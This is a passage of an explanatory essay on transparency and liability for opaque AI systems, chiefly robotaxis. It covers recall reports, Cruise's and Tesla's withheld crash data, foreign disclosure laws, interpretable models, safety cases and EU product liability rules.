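These three items are among the most useful for diagnosing a failure. Outsiders need the version to tell whether a crash happened before or after an update, and the second item to tell whether the system was in a situation it was supposed to handle. The narrative may be the only public description of what the car did. NHTSA tells companies to mark only the confidential words in it and may reject a request for confidentiality. In 2025 Tesla withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes, while Waymo generally allowed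 NHTSA to publish its own, so the public could learn much more about Waymo's crashes than about Tesla's.

Federal policy on disclosure is moving in two directions. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for safety, transparency and evaluation, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A month later, the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, wrote to Congress supporting mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). He also wanted federal rules to override state laws, which could remove state disclosure duties that go beyond federal requirements.

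### The empty field in recall reports

A manufacturer that recalls cars must send NHTSA a report, which the agency publishes. The form has a field called "Description of the cause", which Waymo did not use in three of its reports.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the report gives as the defect | Cause field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25E-034, gates and chains | 1,212 | Collisions caused by how the system detected the barrier or responded to it | "NR" (not reported) |
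| 25E084, school buses | 3,067 | After a change in its predictions, the car moved to avoid blocking the bus | Blank |
| 26E026, flooded roads | 3,791 | The car may slow without stopping | Blank |

A failure can be explained elsewhere in a report when a field is left empty. In NHTSA's published copy of the school bus report, Waymo explains the mechanism under the description of the defect. In the flood report, it gives only a symptom. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), on the gates and chains, is even less informative, because a fault in detection or response could lie almost anywhere in a driving system. Waymo describes the remedy only as "a new software update".

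The regulation behind the form does not appear to require a cause. The 2015 edition of NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* requires a manufacturer to describe the defect, its physical location where that applies, and the risk. The manufacturer must also list the main events that led it to conclude that the defect affected safety, and describe the remedy. Under that text, Waymo could leave the cause field empty without breaking the rule.

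The omission matters more for software than for most mechanical parts. If a manufacturer reports that a brake hose cracks at a certain joint, an engineer knows where to look and can examine a hose. But "ADS software" refers to the whole system, and she cannot buy a copy to test. A simple improvement would be to require manufacturers to enter either a cause or the word "unknown". A blank may now mean that the company has no diagnosis, has one it prefers not to publish, or has put it elsewhere in the form.

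Recall reports can also arrive long after the repair. Waymo had finished updating its cars for the gates and chains by 26 December 2024, but its safety board did not decide on a recall until 1 May 2025. By then NHTSA knew of 16 collisions, seven it had cited itself and nine Waymo had reported during the investigation.

### When a company leaves out the worst part

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

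An investigation that Cruise commissioned found that the system had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, as it was programmed to do after such an impact. A camera had the pedestrian's legs in view, but the system did not keep track of them. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed how they respond after a collision.

Cruise got into much more trouble over what it told the authorities. Its first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. In meetings with officials, employees tried to play the full video, but internet problems interrupted it, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine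 under a deferred prosecution agreement.

To impose these penalties, the authorities had to show only that Cruise knew about the dragging and had left it out, not that the driving software was defective. A duty to report the facts is therefore much easier to enforce than a duty to explain a network, and no company can excuse such an omission by saying that its model is opaque. But the authorities could detect the omission only because a full video existed and they eventually obtained it.

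### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

In Benavides v. Tesla, the victims had to fight for the data themselves. The car had Autopilot, a driver assistance system that left the driver responsible for watching the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone while his Tesla approached a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car ran through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

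Electrek (2025), a trade publication that strongly criticises Tesla's conduct in the case, reports that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to the company within about three minutes of the crash. The snapshot included what the car's cameras had detected. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy on its servers too (Thadani and Siddiqui, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*).

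About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data were corrupted. Tesla maintained for years that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the victims' lawyers got the computers back from the police and hired a hacker known for extracting data from damaged Teslas. Within minutes of opening a copy of the computer's memory, he found the crucial data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later told the court that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

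The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, which at 62 mph is 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The car was still planning a path straight through the parked Tahoe. The victims' lawyers argued that the system should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer argued that the same video proved an attentive driver would have had time to react. Both arguments could be right, since a driver might have seen the junction long before the car detected the Tahoe. An EDR could not have settled the question, because it would have recorded the speed and pedals but not what the cameras had detected.

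In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to reimburse the cost of recovering the data. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety.

It is uncertain how much the missing data affected the verdict. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected it significantly. Two experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), including Koopman, instead emphasised that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers poorly and marketed the system aggressively. In a motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the judge should not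 have let the jury hear about the data. It noted that she had found the link between the handling of the data and the victims' injuries too weak to support punitive damages.

Bloom rejected that motion in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The victims filed their answer in September, and in November Tesla again urged the appeals court to throw out the verdict, blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Future victims may find it harder to get crash data, because the hacker says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

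### What other countries require

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the US still has no performance standard for automated driving. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year project to gather data for the first one, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require the manufacturer to show the authority how it manages safety and to report safety-relevant events after approval. The authority can therefore ask for an explanation before a crash as well as after one. But EU law requires ordinary EDR data to be anonymous and reserves them for research and accident analysis by national authorities, so they are of little direct help to a victim.

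A draft UN regulation would apply a similar approach to automated driving in general. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote in June. It requires a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe), monitoring of the cars in use, and a recorder. Even if adopted in June, it could not apply before 2027, because a UN regulation takes about six months to enter into force after a vote.

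| Country | What must happen to the information | What a victim can get |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The vehicle's keeper stores position, speed, software version and other data around accidents and near misses | The data needed to pursue a claim |
| Britain | Authorised companies give safety information to the government, and independent inspectors investigate incidents | The inspectors' findings, and other evidence through the courts |
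| Japan | The car records when the automated system was operating, and its user keeps the record | Mainly what the police or a court obtains, since police can demand the record |
| China | New types of automated vehicle have needed a standard recorder since January 2026 | The standard covers the recorder, not a victim's access |

Germany gives victims the clearest right to the stored data. Its Road Traffic Act lets a third party who needs the data for an accident claim demand them from the vehicle's keeper. Under such a law, Angulo would have had a right to the data without hiring a hacker, though he might still have needed an expert to interpret them. The right covers only the data listed in the law, which do not include the network's internal state.

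Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses the kind of problem that arose at Cruise by making it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give information that is false or misleading. The offence is more serious if a related incident kills or seriously injures someone. The Act's inspectors aim to reduce future risk, not to assign blame, which may make engineers more willing to speak to them. No serious crash has yet tested these duties, because the government has aimed to bring the Act fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

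### Why the AI Act's right to an explanation rarely applies

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a right to an explanation that may help a misidentified suspect, but it does little to help someone hit by an automated car. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle laws, so only a few of its articles, not including Article 86, apply to AI safety components in cars covered by those laws.

Article 86 would not cover an automated car's driving anyway, because it applies only to decisions made with high-risk systems on a separate list, such as those used for biometrics, hiring or credit. That list includes safety components for managing road traffic, but as critical infrastructure, the one category Article 86 excludes. Article 86 could still apply to something else a robotaxi company does, such as identifying people remotely by their faces.

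The Act may influence cars indirectly. When the European Commission writes new technical rules for vehicles, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include keeping logs. It does not have to do the same for the right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter. The GDPR may entitle an identifiable pedestrian to a copy of the car's footage of her, but footage alone would not show what the network detected.

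### Reasons for secrecy, and how far they go

One reason manufacturers keep crash data confidential is that competitors might learn what a system can do and where it fails. This is a good reason to protect source code, training data and the network's weights, but a crash narrative contains none of these. The time at which a car detected a child might be useful to competitors, but also to engineers trying to prevent the next crash.

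Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold data. Car cameras record passengers, pedestrians and homes, and location data can reveal where someone lives or worships. But a company can blur faces before publishing the video and give the unedited version to investigators and the people involved.

Companies also worry about unfair comparisons, since a fleet that drives ten times as far will probably have more crashes. Publishing the miles driven, which the companies already have, would largely solve that problem. They are reluctant to release other operating figures too. All seven companies that Senator Edward Markey asked refused to say how often remote staff help their cars, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. That number seems relevant to safety, since a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a car past a school bus in Austin.

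Finally, engineers may write less candid reports if a victim's lawyer can read them. US law partly addresses this by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. In Benavides, the judge excluded the opinions and findings of probable cause in an earlier NTSB report on Autopilot. This protects frank investigation, but victims who have read an expert explanation of a crash may still have to pay their own expert to prove it. The facts that investigators collect, such as a log entry that reads "pedestrian detected, 1.3 seconds", don't need the same protection as their opinions, because a lawyer's access to the log doesn't change what the car records.

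### What riders and victims receive

Recall law requires a manufacturer to send the owner of a recalled car a notice describing the defect, the risk and the remedy. Waymo owns all its cars, so in each of the three recalls it told NHTSA that there was no need to notify owners. Robotaxi riders can read the recall reports online, but nobody has to tell them that the reports exist.

Under a 2015 US law, the EDR's data belong to the car's owner or the person leasing it, and others generally need consent, a court order or another legal exception to access them. A robotaxi's owner is usually the company whose conduct is in question. The law does not give owners the same right to other data, such as Tesla's snapshot.

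A victim can start with the police report, NHTSA's crash data and, if the NTSB investigates, its publications. The NTSB lets companies take part in its investigations as parties, and it named Waymo and the local police as parties in Santa Monica. Its rules bar lawyers and anyone who represents people claiming damages from being parties. The girl's family would probably have to sue Waymo and seek a court order to get the logs.

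Many cases end before the public can see such evidence. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family (Streetsblog USA, 2019), and most of what outsiders know about that crash comes from the NTSB. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister say that Tesla offered them a confidential settlement and that they gave up "a lot of money" by refusing it. If they had accepted, the data from the car's computer would probably have stayed private.

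## Could proof of reliability, or a rule on who pays, replace an explanation?

People harmed by an opaque system may wait years for an explanation, and some never get one. Four main proposals aim to make them less dependent on an explanation. Developers could use models that people can read. Regulators could accept proof that a system is reliable instead of an account of how it works. Companies could be required to argue, with evidence, that their systems are safe enough. Or the law could make someone pay for the harm even if nobody finds the cause.

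Two earlier cases can test these proposals. Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon for an incident 300 miles from his home after a face recognition system gave a score of 93%. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out between two vehicles near a school.

### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for interpretable models, whose designers restrict their form so that people can follow them. She objects to the common alternative of building a second model to explain an opaque one. If the second model agrees with the first in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user may not know which those are.

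An explanation can misdescribe how a model works even if it reproduces every one of the model's predictions. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. A second model, built to explain the first, might reproduce its predictions using race, because race is correlated with both age and criminal record in the data. A defendant would then read that race had decided the prediction, although the original model never used race.

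Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of another arrest. It requires more than 130 factors. If each entry had a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of the questionnaires would contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). An algorithm called CORELS found a much shorter model that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person

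- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

However, COMPAS is weak evidence about opaque models. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if the company published it, so it is secret rather than opaque. Its inputs are also facts with a clear meaning, such as age, and Rudin finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data. A single pixel has no such meaning, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless.

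For images, Rudin describes prototype networks, which Chen, Li and colleagues developed. During training, the network selects parts of the training pictures as prototypes, such as the head and throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then compares parts of a new picture with each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities:

score for a category = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Suppose the head prototype has a weight of 2 and the throat prototype a weight of 1. A picture with similarities of 0.9 to the head and 0.4 to the throat scores 2.2 for "sparrow", and the head contributes 1.8 of that. The network itself uses these numbers to compute the score. If one prototype turned out to be a patch of sky, an engineer would have found the kind of fault that Adebayo and colleagues planted in their bird classifier. She could remove that prototype and calculate exactly how the scores would change.

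Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from, though harder to train. But only their last step is easy to understand, because a deep network still computes the similarities. The engineer cannot tell whether that network matched the head's shape, its colour or a blur in the photograph. In the caption to her sparrow example, Rudin writes only that a prototype "seems to be comparing" the heads.

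Face recognition is harder than classifying birds because the system must compare people who were not in its training data, whereas a bird classifier assigns each picture to a species from a fixed list. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* compares faces through small patches, which suits this task better, but a network still computes how similar two patches are. A driving system, unlike a picture classifier, must also predict movement and plan a path.

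Rudin gives a general reason to expect accurate, readable models to exist in many fields. She uses the term "Rashomon set" for the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. She argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can interpret. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that were almost equally accurate, which suggests that such sets can be large. But all 50 were opaque, so a large set may still contain no readable model.

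Her policy proposal is narrower than her title suggests. It would prohibit deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither version would ban an opaque face recognition or driving network that no interpretable model can match, but the reports required by the weaker one would show how much less accurate, if at all, the interpretable methods are.

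*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that separate explanation tools can make doctors who work with AI more accurate, even if the explanations are only approximate. That may be true, but it has to be tested for each use, because some participants in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments approved faulty models even after seeing heat maps.

A readable face comparison might have helped in Dillon's case by showing that the score depended on a few coarse, shadowed patches. It might also have made the officer more confident by pointing to a similar nose. It could not have shown that Dillon was at work. In the case of the girl in Santa Monica, a readable driving model would help engineers find out why the car was doing 17 mph beside a queue of vehicles, but her family would benefit only if Waymo shared the answer.

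### Reliability without reasons

The main argument for the opposite approach comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also led to harmful treatments. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false.

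Insisting on a readable model can therefore lead to more deaths. Suppose an opaque detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000 and a readable one misses 3. Over ten million encounters, the opaque detector misses 100 people and the readable one misses 300. Explaining all 300 failures well would not make up for the additional 200.

A high test score is not enough to replace an explanation, because reliability depends on how the system is used. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept many of them alive. The network was right about deaths under normal care, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. People may also get worse results from a more accurate system if they cannot tell when to overrule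 it.

There is now substantial evidence of this kind for robotaxis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over 7.1 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles.

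| What the study counted | Waymo's miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported to the police | 7.1 million | 55% |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 7.1 million | 80% |
| Claims for property damage | 25.3 million | 88% |
| Claims for bodily injury | 25.3 million | 92% |

Waymo's insurance claims were still 86% lower for property damage and 90% lower for injuries when compared with recent human-driven cars that have modern driver assistance, so the better technology in newer cars does not explain the insurance result. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues extended their comparison to 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They divided the crashes into eleven groups and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

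Two Waymo researchers, Tilia Gode and Trent Victor, co-wrote both the 2025 crash study and an earlier insurance study, so the two lines of evidence are not fully independent. The evidence is also much stronger for injuries than for deaths. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, while American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles. Even if a fleet had no deaths in 200 million miles, the 3/n rule would support only a claim that its death rate is below 1.5 per 100 million miles.

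As with test scores, a good average can hide a dangerous fault. These invented figures compare injuries over the same distance:

| Where the injury happened | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| At intersections | 60 | 5 |
| Around stopped school buses | 2 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 38 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |

The robotaxis injure 80% fewer people overall, which is a strong reason to allow them, but they injure three times as many around school buses. A parent whose child is one of the six can reasonably ask why the company did not correct the fault after the first injury. The overall improvement does not justify leaving the fault in place, because the company could correct it and keep the improvement.

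Dividing crashes into types helps only if the types match the fault. For example, injuries around school buses could be spread over several types, such as collisions with pedestrians and collisions between vehicles.

The girl's case is similar. Waymo's record may justify letting its cars drive near her school, but it cannot show whether this car should have slowed down earlier. Dillon's case has no comparable record, because nobody knows how often police arrest the wrong person after a face search. Even a very low rate would not justify arresting him without checking where he had been.

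### An argument that the system is safe enough

The draft UN regulation would require a safety case for automated driving. British operators of nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms already have to write one. The main claim in a safety case is that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and the document must define "acceptably safe". The writer divides this claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, explains why the evidence is sufficient, and lists the assumptions.

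Suppose a company claims that its robotaxis illegally pass fewer than 1 in 100,000 stopped school buses. Part of its safety case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises an extended stop arm | Tests on recordings in varied light and weather | A type of bus missing from the recordings |
| The car stays until the arm goes in | A fixed rule and simulations | A software release that gives another rule priority |
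| One wrong answer from a remote assistant cannot make the car pass | Simulations with wrong answers | A command that bypasses the rule |
| The company notices violations | Checks of the cars' records against the buses' cameras | Violations that neither of them records |

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the third claim would have been false for Waymo in Austin in January 2026. A reviewer could have found this out beforehand, without studying the network, by asking what happens after a wrong answer.

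A safety case can hold despite a failure whose cause is unknown if something else limits the harm. Suppose the main network misses an extended stop arm once in 1,000 encounters, and a separate detector also misses it once in 1,000. If their failures are independent, they miss it together only once in a million encounters. But if both use the same camera, and low sun blinds it once in 2,000 encounters, they miss the arm together at least 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

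An engineer who does not know why the network fails will struggle to rule out a shared cause like this, which makes the argument harder to prove even when there is a second safeguard. She could measure how often both detectors fail together, but she would need about three million encounters without a joint failure to show a rate below one in a million. If a failure contradicts one of the argument's claims, the company should stop relying on that claim until it has repaired the fault, added another safeguard or restricted the system's use. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways after its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes fits this approach.

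The company usually writes its own safety case and wants it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe. A safety case therefore needs a critical reviewer independent of the company.

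A safety case for police face searches would have to include the claim that officers do not arrest people on a match alone. The Pinellas County sheriff could have cited his office's training, but a reviewer might have demanded an audit of earlier arrests or a prosecutor's check before each warrant. Either could have exposed the problem before police arrested Dillon.

In Santa Monica, a reviewer could have examined the car's speed. If a car starts braking 0.3 seconds after a child appears and slows by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 6.4 m to stop from 17 mph and about 2.8 m from 10 mph. At 17 mph it would hit a child who stepped out 5 m ahead, while at 10 mph it would stop in time. Parents and regulators do not need to understand the network to discuss whether 17 mph is acceptable beside a queue of cars near a school.

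### Compensation without a proven cause

A safety case may prevent injuries, but it does not compensate people who are still injured. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes compensation easier to get when a product is too complex for the victim to investigate. It applies to products that companies first market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A substantial modification or update after that date may also bring an older product under the directive, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

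The directive treats software as a product and does not require proof of negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to identify the training data or weights responsible. A company that builds robotaxis for its own fleet counts as a manufacturer. It cannot avoid liability on the grounds that the defect arrived in a later software update under its control.

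Suppose the Santa Monica crash had happened in the EU, with a car covered by the directive. The girl's claim could proceed as follows:

1. Under Article 9, she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the school's video and her medical records. The court then orders the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. She could request the logged times and the predicted path that the public accounts of the crash leave out. The court can protect trade secrets and tell the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
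2. Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the car broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.
3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect.
4. If proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both. She must still show that whatever she cannot prove is likely.

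The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The crash alone would probably not count as an obvious malfunction, since a careful human driver might also have hit a child who ran out between two vehicles. To show that a defect was likely, her expert might use the logs to argue that the car detected her in time but braked half a second late, and nobody would have to explain the delay. The court could also reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault.

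A company can be required to disclose only the evidence it has. If it denied having the data, as Tesla did in Benavides, a European court would have to conclude that the denial was wrong before it could presume a defect from the failure to disclose.

A company can also defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Being unable to explain the defect is not enough, so the maker of an opaque model should not succeed with this defence if simulating a child running out between two cars would have exposed the failure. Countries may remove the defence for specific categories of product.

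EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished and reports no significant progress in 13 countries. The list of finished countries omits Germany, which published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In a country that has not passed such a law, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

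National rules also differ, although the directive is meant to make them uniform. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", so a victim there needs to show only that the claim is difficult to prove. German courts can also order disclosure from suppliers and safety authorities, which could help if a carmaker bought its network from another company. But these third parties may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and their refusal does not create a presumption that the product was defective. Britain still has its older rules. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that Britain's Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products, with a final report expected in late 2027.

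In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. An injured person generally has to prove that the product was more likely than not defective and that the defect caused the harm. No general rule eases this burden for technically complex products, although many courts let a jury infer a defect from an accident that would not normally happen without one. Claimants have broad powers to demand documents and question witnesses before trial, which partly makes up for the heavier burden. These powers were not enough in Benavides.

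The European directive would do little for someone in Dillon's position. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data, but not loss of liberty itself. If an arrest caused a psychological illness, the victim could claim for the illness and the resulting losses, but would still have to link the illness to a defect in the software. Otherwise he would need another legal basis, such as police negligence.

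The EU had planned to make such claims easier as well. Its proposed AI Liability Directive would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Courts therefore still decide most such cases under national fault laws.

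For road accidents, German law has a simpler rule that requires no proof of a defect. The keeper of a motor vehicle is generally liable for injuries it causes, even without fault. In July 2026 the German parliament extended no-fault liability to keepers of e-scooters, who had been exempt, according to dpa-AFX's *Strengere Haftungsregeln bei E-Scooter-Unfällen* (2026). Under such a rule, a robotaxi company that keeps its own fleet would normally have to compensate a pedestrian injured by one of its cars, whatever the car's network had computed.

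Having to pay gives the company a reason to find the cause, but not always a strong enough one. Suppose a fault injures ten people a year and the company pays each €50,000. If finding and fixing the fault costs €2 million, the repair takes four years to pay for itself. A company that cares only about money might keep compensating victims instead, and the injuries would continue unless a regulator required it to fix the fault or restrict the cars.
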